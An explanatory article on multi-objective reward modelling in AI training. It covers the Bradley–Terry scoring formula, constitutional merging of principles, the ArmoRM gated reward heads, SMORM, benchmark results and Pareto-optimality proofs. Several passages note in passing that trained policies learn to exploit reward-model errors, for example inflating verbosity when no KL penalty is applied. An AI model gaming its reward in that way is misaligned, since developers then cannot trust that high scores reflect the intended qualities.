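# Separate Rewards for Separate Principles: Reward Heads, Gating Networks and Pareto Methods in AI Training

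## How many principles become one reward

Multi-objective alignment is a family of methods for training AI models to meet several standards at once, such as being helpful, honest and harmless. Each standard is a principle, which papers also call an attribute or objective. Most training uses a single number to represent all the principles together. If one answer scores 2.1 and another 1.4, the first counts as better, but the scores don't show whether it was more honest or just more useful. Multi-objective methods score each principle separately and combine the scores later. How much this changes the finished model is an open question, and the answer depends partly on how ordinary training produces the single number.

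### From comparisons to a score

A language model first learns to continue text. To turn it into an assistant, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, set out what became the usual recipe. The team fine-tuned GPT-3, an earlier language model, on answers that people had written. Contractors from a pool of about 40 then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number.

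The link between comparisons and scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response *a* has the score r(a) and response *b* the score r(b), the probability that a judge prefers *a* is

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

If the scores are equal, *a* has an even chance of winning. If *a* leads by 1, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) until the formula gives high probability to the verdicts people gave. Only the gap between two scores matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. The InstructGPT team shifted the scale so that human-written answers averaged zero.

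In the last stage the language model becomes the policy, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process tends to overshoot, because a reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model. For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity to maximise, on average, is

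$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used this penalty. A typical β is small: the experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05, and 0.0325 with larger reward models, which are harder to exploit. At β = 0.05, an answer that the policy has made ten times as likely as before pays about 0.12 points of reward. The penalty bears on trade-offs between principles as well, since the policy moves towards the balance in the reward only as far as β lets it.

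### Merging before the reward exists

Scalarization combines several principle scores into one number. Early scalarization does this before the reward model is trained, and late scalarization does it afterwards.

In the simplest early case, InstructGPT, annotators combined the principles themselves by giving one overall ranking. When they labelled training data, they had to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. The team reversed this order for the final evaluation because it cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. The reward model therefore learned a different priority from the one used in the evaluation, and the ranked pairs don't record which priority the annotators followed.

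Developers can collect verdicts on each principle separately, as Anthropic did with helpfulness and harmlessness for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Reward models trained mainly on one of these qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other, so the two qualities conflicted in those data. However, separate collection does not keep principles apart if a single reward model then learns from both sets of verdicts.

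Constitutional AI, which replaces part of the human labelling with a written list of principles, merges those principles in a similar way. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 principles, all about harmlessness. Their assistant produced two answers to each prompt that invited a harmful answer, and a second model judged which answer better satisfied one principle drawn at random from the 16. This gave 182,831 comparisons. The team added 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness and trained one reward model on both sets. The reward model receives the prompt and the answer, but not the principle used in the comparison.

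Harmlessness made up 57% of these comparisons, but that does not amount to a weight of 0.57, because the harmlessness and helpfulness comparisons came from different prompts. The reward model could learn to look for harmlessness where a request is dangerous and for helpfulness elsewhere. The 16 principles, however, all applied to the same pool of prompts, so how often an idea appears among them does act as its weight. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) had to address this when it built a constitution from 275 statements by members of the American public. Three people merged near-duplicates by hand so that an idea would not gain influence merely because several participants had submitted it. (Anthropic's own list, used as the comparison, contained the word "harmless" six times.) The paper also considered drawing principles in proportion to public agreement, which would have made the weights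 explicit, but decided against it.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study reward models trained on comparisons that judges decided by different criteria, and call the missing criterion "hidden context". They prove that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the others, and not necessarily by average score across the criteria. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a reward function that can take any value for each response, and a mild penalty on large scores. Suppose judges decide 60% of comparisons on helpfulness and 40% on harmlessness, and one answer is slightly more helpful than its only rival but far more harmful. It wins 60% of the time and ranks first, regardless of how much more harmful it is.

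At least one version of Constitutional AI loses somewhat less than this. Bai and colleagues trained on the feedback model's probabilities, so a confident verdict counted for more than a less certain one. When the feedback model reasoned step by step, however, its verdicts became nearly certain, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, which tightly restricts how much any verdict can count. Merging the principles also makes it hard to trace the effect of any one of them. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows the individual principles in its constitution.

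Constitutions have since grown from short lists into long documents. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly describes factors and priorities for the model to weigh in "holistic judgments". Enterprise AI World reported that Claude uses the text to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Such a ranking still gives only one result per comparison, however many considerations went into it.

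### Four answers and two scores

Some vocabulary is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a reward model scores answers to one question from 0 to 1 on two principles.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 |

B beats D on both principles, so D is a poor choice whichever principle matters more. Switching between any two of A, B and C means gaining on one principle and losing on the other. An option is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative is at least as good on every principle and better on at least one. A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal, and together they make up the Pareto front. Whether an option is Pareto-optimal depends on which others are available, so D would be Pareto-optimal too if B were not on offer.

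Pareto comparisons rule out D without anyone having to say how much harmlessness is worth. Because they don't weigh the principles against each other, they cannot pick a winner among the remaining answers. Picking one requires an aggregation rule, a formula or judge that does the scalarization. The most common rule is a weighted sum. Its weights form a preference vector, a list of non-negative numbers, one per principle, that add up to one. With the preference vector (0.7, 0.3), answer A gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

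The same definitions apply to whole policies, using average scores over many prompts instead of scores for one answer. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) states them in that form. When principles conflict, a developer may want a set of policies spread along the front instead of one compromise. In question answering, for example, a complete answer is likely to contain something irrelevant, and a strictly relevant one may leave something out (*Merge and Guide*, 2025).

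### Where the scores can meet

Developers can combine principles at five points between the annotator and the user.

- In the label. An annotator gives one verdict, or someone collapses separate ratings afterwards. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, describe how this happens to UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings from 1 to 5 for qualities such as honesty and truthfulness. Once developers have turned the ratings into winners and losers, a pair with scores of 1 and 5 carries the same label as a pair with 2 and 3.
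- In the reward model. The network has several outputs, or reward heads, one per principle, and a formula turns them into one score. In ArmoRM, the model that Wang and colleagues built, a small network called a gate reads the prompt and sets the weights.
- In the training update. The rewards stay apart until the moment the policy changes. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators ranked each pair twice. Asked how to become a serial killer, a model gave two answers, of which the more complete one won on helpfulness and lost on harmlessness. The training algorithm then balanced the two objectives.
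- In the model's parameters. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one policy per reward from a shared starting point and averaged the policies' parameters, with proportions that a user can pick afterwards.
- At the moment of use. A reward model can steer the text while the policy is writing it. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) combines such steering with a policy that has separate heads. Steering helped most with mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, and the heads already helped considerably with vaguer aims such as honesty and engagement.

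Merging in the label is early scalarization. The other four are late.

### Two theses

The separation thesis holds that keeping a score for each principle changes which trade-offs a model makes. One argument for it is that separate scores can preserve margins that a single verdict discards. Another comes from Rame and colleagues, who object that in ordinary training engineers settle the trade-offs before anyone has seen the results, and who expect choices made afterwards to be better informed. Roijers and colleagues support this expectation, arguing that setting weights in advance means weighing hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. For example, a planner who cannot put a price on a scenic view may still be able to choose between two finished plans for a railway line.

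The opposing view, the postponement thesis, is that separating rewards only moves the choice of weights to another time and another person. Roijers and colleagues also state this view best. Someone has to select a policy before it goes into use, and that selection collapses several values into one. This may be hidden in a user's thoughts, they write, "but it nonetheless occurs". They add that if the weights are known and the rule is a weighted sum, a problem with many rewards becomes an ordinary problem with one. The best policy is then the same whether the scores are added up before training or during it.

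That argument is sound if the scores are given, but in practice developers have to learn them. The Borda result shows that a reward learned from mixed verdicts need not equal the weighted sum of rewards learned separately. A fair test of the two theses would keep the principles, data, weights and β the same and change only the stage at which the scores are combined. If the resulting policies make the same trade-offs, the result favors the postponement thesis. A difference that appears only because a new person chose new weights would not be evidence for separation, since the postponement thesis predicts that too.

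### When, who and by what rule

Arguments about separate rewards often run together three matters that can vary independently.

One difference between methods is when they set the weights. Sometimes the weights can't be set until after the planning is done. Roijers and colleagues imagine a transport system that must balance delays against pollution while the price of pollution credits changes daily. Recomputing the whole plan every morning may be infeasible, so the planners prepare a set of plans in advance and pick one once they know the price. A gating network is harder to classify this way, because it sets new weights for every prompt but learns how to set them during training.

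Who sets the weights is a separate question from when they are set, and setting them late is not automatically more democratic. A company can average several policies, fix the proportions itself and release a single model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, by contrast, members of the public supplied the principles for a constitution that fed into early merging. Even then, the influence is uneven. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that principles most participants chose would govern the model for everybody, including users who reject them.

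The aggregation rule need not be a weighted sum. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, argue that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule. They kept the principles fixed and predicted people's preferences in two ways: either a language model read the whole list and decided, or each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. Across 18 combinations of datasets and models, the two methods agreed on 73% of comparisons, against the 50% expected by chance. Clearer principles raised agreement to 78%. With the original principles, the language model matched human choices somewhat more often than the majority vote did (64.5% against 60.7%). With the clearer ones, the two methods did about equally well, so accuracy does little to settle which method interprets the list correctly.

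OpenAI used another kind of rule in its instructions for evaluating InstructGPT. Contractors were to favour the more truthful and harmless answer in most cases. They could choose the other answer if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, provided the task was not a high-stakes one such as medical advice. No fixed set of weights reproduces this rule, because the same scores for two answers can lead to one choice on a medical question and the opposite choice in a chat about films. The rules differ most in whether gains on one principle can make up for a failure on another. Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain in helpfulness can offset a loss of harmlessness, while a rule that sets a minimum for every principle allows no such offset below the minimum.

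## Reward models with a score for each principle and a learned gate

No fixed set of weights suits every prompt. Safety matters much more when someone asks about mixing household chemicals than when someone wants help with an integral. To address this, ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang and colleagues released in June 2024, scores each answer on 19 qualities and uses a gate to set the weights of those scores for each prompt. Later researchers have reused the gate and compared their own models with ArmoRM.

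### From an answer to 19 scores

ArmoRM builds on an older reward model, which Hanze Dong and colleagues had trained on comparisons in the usual way. That model came from Llama-3 8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues kept everything except its final output layer. The part they kept, the backbone, reads a prompt x and an answer y and condenses them into a long list of numbers called features, f(x,y). Each reward head multiplies the features by its own parameters and adds up the products:

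$$r_i(x,y) = w_i \cdot f(x,y)$$

The heads learned from about 585,000 rated examples in eight datasets. In HelpSteer, people rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated honesty, truthfulness, instruction-following and helpfulness, and gave an overall score. Only one of the remaining heads covers safety. Five others cover qualities of computer code, and three predict scores that name no particular quality. The 19 heads don't represent 19 distinct principles, because at least two predict overall quality, which already combines several qualities.

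The team converted all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and trained the heads to minimise the squared error:

$$\sum_i \big(r_i(x,y) - \text{rating}_i\big)^2$$

Predicting 0.8 for a rating of 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.09. Most examples have ratings for only a few of the 19 qualities, so the sum of errors leaves out the missing ones. The two helpfulness scores kept separate heads because they came from different judges who had followed different instructions. The backbone's parameters stayed frozen during this step, so ordinary linear regression on a CPU was enough to fit the heads.

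### Removing the preference for length

Most of the heads gave higher scores to longer answers. The gate could not fix this, because its weights are never negative and so cannot subtract anything. The team therefore corrected each head before the gate saw it:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i \, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They chose λ for each head so that the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity across the answers in UltraFeedback. If λ is 0.5 for helpfulness, an answer that scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for verbosity gets a corrected score of 0.5, while a shorter one that scores 0.7 and 0.2 gets 0.6 and ranks higher.

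This correction is itself a decision about trade-offs. If longer answers in UltraFeedback really were more helpful on average, it removes some credit for helpfulness along with the bias. It also guarantees zero correlation only across that dataset as a whole, so length may still raise or lower scores on other kinds of prompts.

### The gate

The gate is a small network with three hidden layers. It reads the backbone's features for the prompt alone and produces one number per head, z₁ to z₁₉. A softmax function turns these into positive weights that sum to one, and the final score is a weighted sum:

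$$g_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} \qquad\qquad R(x,y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y)$$

In the earlier example, answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, and answer C has the reverse scores. If the gate puts 0.8 of the weight on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, A gets 0.74 and C gets 0.26. If the weights are swapped, the totals are reversed. This resembles W. D. Ross's account of moral duties, whose weight depends on the situation, but the gate's weights depend only on the prompt, so they are the same for every answer to it. If an innocent question receives one ordinary answer and one dangerous answer, the gate cannot give harmlessness more weight because of the dangerous one.

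A little algebra shows how much the separate heads contribute. Every head is linear in the same features, so the whole score can be rewritten as

$$R(x,y) = u(x) \cdot f(x,y), \qquad u(x) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,\big(w_i - \lambda_i w_{\text{verbose}}\big)$$

For any single prompt, ArmoRM is equivalent to a reward model with one head. If the gate gave every prompt the same weights, one head could replace all 19.

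If the heads are fitted by linear regression and every example has a rating for every quality, fitting the heads separately and adding their scores in fixed proportions gives the same reward as adding the ratings in those proportions and fitting one head. Early and late scalarization are then equivalent, as the postponement thesis predicts. ArmoRM doesn't meet these conditions, because its examples have different sets of ratings and its weights vary with the prompt.

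### What the gate learns from

To train the gate, the team froze the heads as well and used about a million comparisons from ten datasets. The loss is again Bradley–Terry, but it multiplies the gap between the two scores by a scaling factor that is also adjusted in training. The scores lie very close together, so the factor starts at 100, which turns a gap of 0.02 into 2.

Differentiating the loss shows what a single comparison does to the gate. If the model gave the actual winner a probability P of winning, the pressure to raise the weight of head i is proportional to

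$$(1 - P)\,\big(r'_{i,\text{chosen}} - r'_{i,\text{rejected}}\big)$$

Weight therefore moves towards the heads that scored the winner higher, and it moves furthest when the model had predicted that the other answer would win. A weight learned this way reflects how well a head predicts the verdicts on similar prompts, which can differ from how important the quality it scores is. If both answers to a certain kind of prompt are nearly always safe, their safety scores hardly differ, so training does little to raise the weight on safety for those prompts.

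Each of these verdicts merges several criteria into one overall preference. UltraFeedback supplied 340,000 of the pairs, about a third of the total. Its separate ratings had already trained five of the heads, and a version that kept only the winner and loser of each pair then helped train the gate. The data used to set the weights therefore lacks the margins that the heads preserved.

The gate can recover some of the "hidden context" that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe, since it can learn that judges cared about safety on one kind of prompt and correctness on another. But it cannot distinguish between judges, so if half of them compare answers to the same prompts by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, it fits a compromise between the two.

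### Results on RewardBench

RewardBench is a collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model is right when it gives the better answer the higher score, so guessing gets about 50%. The overall score averages the categories, with older test sets ("prior sets") counting half. Wang and colleagues reported these results:

| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior sets |
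|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| Bradley–Terry model, 8B | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| Nvidia's HelpSteer2 model, 340B | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 67.4 |

ArmoRM's backbone came from the 8B Bradley–Terry model. ArmoRM beat that model by 5.4 points overall because of large gains on hard chat questions and reasoning, but scored 2.5 points lower on ordinary chat and 0.6 lower on the prior sets. It nearly matched a model more than 40 times its size overall, although it trailed by 10.3 points on hard chat. The overall scores are close partly because of the prior sets. Without them, ArmoRM averages 90.8 and the larger model 92.0. The larger model also has separate heads for five qualities, so this is not a comparison between one head and many.

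The 5.4 points are hard to interpret because ArmoRM added the heads, the gate, the length correction and a large amount of data all at once. RewardBench's reasoning category consists of mathematics and code, and ArmoRM's training data included 80,000 comparisons of mathematical reasoning steps and 50,000 of code. This data might have helped a model with one head just as much.

The ArmoRM paper does not report two simple controls that would have helped separate the effect of the gate from the effect of its training data. Training a single new head on the same frozen backbone with the gate's million comparisons would have shown how much the data contribute. The gate's own contribution could have been measured by combining the 19 heads with fixed weights instead.

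### How ArmoRM fared later

Other tests found ArmoRM competitive, but no better than good models with one head. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared reward models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science, code and instruction-following. ArmoRM scored almost the same as Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a single-head model of the same size, with 0.567 against 0.566 on one measure and 0.599 against 0.602 on another. Skywork's developers trained it on about 80,000 comparisons, far fewer than ArmoRM's, but they started from a newer Llama model, so the result does not isolate the effect of having one head.

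RM-Bench tests whether reward models confuse style with substance. In its hard category, the better answer is short and the worse one is long. ArmoRM got 50.1% right there, no better than guessing, so the length correction had not solved the problem. Skywork did worse, at 46.6%, but beat ArmoRM by 6.5 points when the better answer was longer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared nine models in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* and found that ArmoRM had the second-lowest average across all categories, at 67.8. They suspect that heads for complexity and verbosity add noise, which can outweigh small differences in correctness.

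Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the original test harder in *RewardBench 2*, which uses mostly new prompts and, in most categories, requires a reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original. Scores on the two tests agreed less closely for other developers' models than for models the team trained itself, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the old benchmark. ArmoRM is not in the list of top models, whose scores range from 84.1 down to 72.5. It remains a standard example of its type, though, and was the only model with separate scores among the five in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026).

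A difference of a few points on such a benchmark may have little effect on the policy. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models. Those with decent scores, from 49.8 to 68.5 on the new test, produced policies of similar quality. Policy quality depended more on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same line of models. Benchmark accuracy also doesn't show how a reward model trades one principle against another, because each test item only checks whether the model prefers the answer that is better overall.

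### Many heads against one on the same data

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) ran a much cleaner comparison at Nvidia in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated each answer on five qualities, then said which of two answers they preferred and how strongly. The team could therefore train different kinds of reward model on the same prompts and responses, starting from the same 70B Llama model.

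| Reward model | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Five heads, trained on ratings | 92.4 |
| One head, trained on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| One head, trained on comparisons | 91.5 |
| One head, comparisons weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| One head, helpfulness ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

Adding four more heads to the helpfulness head did not improve the overall score and helped only on hard chat questions, by 1.3 points. The differences are small enough that the ranking could change in another run, but there is no sign of a general benefit from more heads.

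Weighted comparisons seem to let developers keep information about margins, an argued advantage of separate scores, without scoring each principle separately. With a single head, counting a pair in which one answer was "much better" three times as much as a pair in which it was "slightly better" raised the score from 91.5 to 92.7.

However, this was not a demanding test of separate reward heads. None of the five qualities was harmlessness or honesty, and the annotators' overall preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with differences in helpfulness, which left little for separate scores to add.

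*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a case with more disagreement, training reward models on people's comparisons of simulated robot movements. Its model has four heads and a gate, and with only one head it is identical to an earlier model, PrefMMT. On six walking and running tasks, policies trained with the four-head version averaged 84.3, compared with 77.4 for the one-head version. On five manipulation tasks the averages were closer, at 74.6 with four heads and 73.4 with one, and the one-head version did clearly better at opening a door.

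The gap was negligible when 10 annotators judged the movements and widened as the pool grew to 100, although the number of comparisons stayed the same. This may be because a single head has to average over people who use different criteria. Four heads also have more parameters than one, but a larger model alone would not explain why the advantage appeared only with a varied group of annotators.

PrefMoE is better evidence for gating than for separate principles, because its heads have no names or ratings of their own. They are trained on overall preferences, and researchers can only guess afterwards that one tracks a stable gait and another forward speed. Its gate also takes the whole movement being scored as input, whereas ArmoRM's gate takes only the prompt and not the answer being scored.

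### Training an overall head and separate heads together

Detailed ratings are scarcer than simple comparisons: HelpSteer2 has about 20,000 rated examples, while comparison datasets run to hundreds of thousands. Zhang and colleagues use both kinds of data in a method called SMORM. One backbone feeds an overall head, trained on comparisons, and several attribute heads, trained on ratings. Training uses the sum of the two losses and, unlike in ArmoRM, also updates the backbone.

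They expect each kind of head to help the other. Comparisons teach the backbone what people prefer overall, which makes up for the small number of ratings. Ratings teach it to distinguish correctness from, say, length, which makes the overall score harder for a policy to exploit. Part of the argument is a theorem about the average of the K attribute scores:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i(x,y) \;\ge\; c\, r_{\text{overall}}(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

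A high overall score therefore guarantees a minimum average attribute score. The proof splits the attribute heads into a component in the same direction as the overall head and a remainder. The constant c comes from the shared component, and ε bounds the remainder. The result requires bounded features, fully trained heads and attributes that, taken together, do not conflict with overall preference.

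That last condition limits what the theorem guarantees when principles conflict. The further the attributes diverge from the overall verdict, the larger ε can become and the lower the floor. Honesty could also fall as the overall score rises without lowering the average, provided helpfulness rose enough to compensate. According to a second theorem, joint training reduces the error of both kinds of head, given enough data, because each new task adds information about the shared backbone. This theorem also assumes that the attributes and the overall score are positively correlated.

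Joint training improved both kinds of head in the experiments. With a 7B Mistral model, 40,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings, the RewardBench score rose from 68.5 to 77.8 for the overall head and from 66.0 to 79.9 for the attribute heads. But some of the gain could come from extra data, because the jointly trained models were trained on both datasets and each baseline on only one.

In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed that difference by deriving winners and losers from the UltraFeedback ratings and training a 3B model with and without attribute heads. Adding the attribute heads raised the overall head's score from 52.9 to 56.4. Most of that gain came from reasoning, which rose from 36.7 to 49.6, still the level of guessing. Hard chat rose by 2.7 points, while ordinary chat and safety fell slightly. This is weak evidence that separate ratings help when the underlying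 data are the same.

The team also added an ArmoRM-style gate to an 8B version. It scored 90.4 on RewardBench without the prior sets, after training on about one-sixteenth as much data as ArmoRM. The team lists the same 90.4 for ArmoRM, slightly below the 90.8 that follows from the ArmoRM paper's own figures. (It started from a newer Llama model and used the Skywork comparisons. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Skywork later removed 4,957 pairs from that collection because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts.)

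The team also trained a 2B policy with no KL penalty, which makes errors in the reward easier to exploit. When the reward came from an ordinary single-head model, the policy's answers became more complex and more verbose, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence declined. When it came from SMORM's overall head, all five attributes improved. These measurements relied on SMORM's own attribute heads, so the same model supplied the reward and part of the evidence. As an outside judge on 500 prompts, GPT-4o preferred the SMORM-trained policy to the ordinary one in 71% to 76% of cases, depending on the training data.

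In those runs the policy was trained on a single score from one head, and averaging in the attribute heads made little further difference. If the effect is real, it comes from what the backbone learned from the separate ratings. That favours the separation thesis for training the reward model, but gives no reason to keep the scores separate afterwards.

### What people choose and what training fits

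Human choices shape the trade-offs in a reward model with a learned gate, although it can seem that the data alone settled them. In ArmoRM, training fitted the parameters of the heads and the gate, but people decided which qualities got a head, treated length as a bias to remove, ruled out negative weights, and let strong scores compensate for weak ones. They also chose the ten sets of comparisons used to train the gate. Because the sets are combined, larger ones have more influence on the weights, as repeated principles did in the constitutions described earlier.

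In some designs, developers set all the weights themselves. Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026), in *IntelliAsk*, built a reward model that scores peer reviewers' questions on effort, evidence and grounding. Three heads each give a 0 or a 1, and the reward is their sum. A question with no basis in the paper under review can therefore earn two points out of three. These equal weights are easier to see and dispute than ArmoRM's, which come from a network trained on a million verdicts. For Llama 2, Meta also wrote a rule by hand for switching between two reward models.

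ArmoRM learns its weights from the overall judgements in its training data. GPT-4 made those judgements for the UltraFeedback pairs. No user chose the weights, and the developers did not choose them directly.

Developers could still replace the gate's weights with their own, which a model with one head does not allow. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason for the design, with the example that a developer who found that 60% of a score came from length could move all the weight to helpfulness. That would work only as well as the helpfulness head measures helpfulness. The paper's one evaluation, on RewardBench, uses only the learned gate, so it does not show how the model performs with weights set by a person.

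## What mathematics says about Pareto-optimal policies and weights

Developers who want to avoid setting weights could train many policies, keep only the Pareto-optimal ones (those that no other policy dominates), and pick from these. But if policies can choose between answers at random, as language models usually do, every Pareto-optimal policy is the best one under some weighted sum, so picking one still implies weights, even if nobody had them in mind. This supports the postponement thesis, though less than it may seem to, because weights that fit one choice need not fit the next.

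### Why some weights always fit

Suppose a policy gives the four answers from the earlier example with fixed probabilities. The answers' scores, with helpfulness listed first, are (0.9, 0.1) for A, (0.45, 0.45) for B, (0.1, 0.9) for C and (0.4, 0.4) for D. The policy's average scores give a point that lies among these four. The proof that weights exist has four steps.

1. Take any two policies. A third policy can toss a coin at the start and then follow one of them, which puts its average scores halfway between theirs. Biased coins reach every other point on the line between the two. A set that contains the whole line between any two of its points is convex, so the attainable average scores form a convex set. Here it is a triangle with corners at A, C and D, and B lies inside it.
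2. Pick a Pareto-optimal policy with average scores R, and consider all the points that are higher than R on every principle. This region is convex too. No attainable point lies in it, because a policy there would dominate the one we picked.
3. If two convex sets have no point in common, a straight line can separate them. With three principles the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane. It has to pass through R, where the two sets meet, so it touches the attainable set without cutting into it. Mathematicians call this a supporting hyperplane.
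4. The line consists of the points where some weighted sum of the scores is constant. None of the weights can be negative, because the region of better points extends indefinitely towards higher scores, and a negative weight would eventually put part of it on the wrong side. Dividing the weights by their total gives a preference vector w.

Every attainable point v is on the lower side of the line, so

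$$\sum_i w_i R_i \;\ge\; \sum_i w_i v_i$$

and the policy we picked has the highest weighted sum available.

Grand-Clément (2026) proves this for policies that make long sequences of decisions in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) proves a version for two parties who share a machine. For this version to hold, the machine must be able to draw a random number before it starts and use it to choose which policy to follow.

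With two principles, the slope of the line is the rate at which one score trades off against the other. Between A and C, a policy that gains one point of helpfulness loses one point of harmlessness, so the weights are (0.5, 0.5). These weights depend on the units. If harmlessness ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the same policies would have weights of about 0.99 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness. A weight therefore doesn't measure the importance of a principle unless the scales are comparable.

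### Zero weights, corners and flat edges

If all the weights are positive, a policy that maximises the weighted sum must be Pareto-optimal, since any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. A weight of zero removes this guarantee. For example, a fifth answer that scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.05 for harmlessness would tie with A if all the weight were on helpfulness, even though A dominates it. Such an answer is only weakly Pareto-optimal, which means that no alternative beats it on every principle.

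For some shapes of the attainable set, a Pareto-optimal policy may maximize the weighted sum of scores only when one principle has zero weight. If the attainable scores filled a quarter of a circle with radius 1, the policy at (1, 0) would be Pareto-optimal, but it would maximize the weighted sum only if harmlessness had zero weight, because the arc is vertical at that point. Grand-Clément shows that if the attainable set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some preference vector without zeros. The set is a polytope whenever the number of options is finite and all the principles judge the same process, as when several reward heads score texts of limited length.

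A policy at a corner of the Pareto front is optimal for many different weights. For example, a policy that always gives A is optimal for any weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 1, so someone who sees only the policy cannot tell whether its makers valued the two principles equally or ignored harmlessness completely.

Along a flat edge, many policies are optimal for the same preference vector. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), always giving A, always giving C and every mixture of the two have the same weighted sum, so the merged reward gives an even mix no higher score than any other. If the weight on helpfulness rises to 0.51, the best policy always gives A, and if it falls to 0.49, the best policy always gives C. A developer who wants the even mix therefore can't count on getting it by adding up the scores before training, even with the right weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang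 and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar pair of options to argue that weighted sums give developers poor control.

### What the KL penalty changes

Actual training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and this breaks the tie. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. That condition fixes the ratio between their probabilities:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(B)} \; e^{(R(A) - R(B))/\beta}$$

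R here is the merged reward. This example leaves out D and assumes the starting model gives A, B and C equally often. With equal weights, A and C each have a reward of 0.5 and B has 0.45. If β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives A and C each e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as often as B. A and C therefore each appear about 38% of the time, and B about 23%.

Small changes in the weights now have moderate effects. Raising the weight on helpfulness to 0.55 moves the shares to about 54%, 22% and 24%, whereas without the penalty the policy would have switched to A alone. The starting model also matters, and equal weights do not lead to equal treatment of the principles unless it was balanced too. If it gave A 80% of the time and the others 10% each, training with equal weights would produce a policy that gives A 83% of the time.

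The penalised policy averages about 0.49 on both principles, slightly less than the 0.5 that a coin toss between A and C would achieve. It is Pareto-optimal only if closeness to the starting model counts as a further objective. The proof still works with that objective included, because a mixture of two policies never has a larger KL divergence from the starting model than the two policies have on average. β is the weight on closeness.

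### An answer that no weights select

The guarantee fails if the model has to give one fixed answer. With weight w on helpfulness, A scores 0.1 + 0.8w, C scores 0.9 − 0.8w, and B always scores 0.45. B beats C only if w is above 0.5625 and beats A only if w is below 0.4375, so no weighted sum selects B. This means B is not a supported point, although it is Pareto-optimal among the four fixed answers. If policies may randomise, B is no longer Pareto-optimal, because the coin toss between A and C averages (0.5, 0.5) and dominates it.

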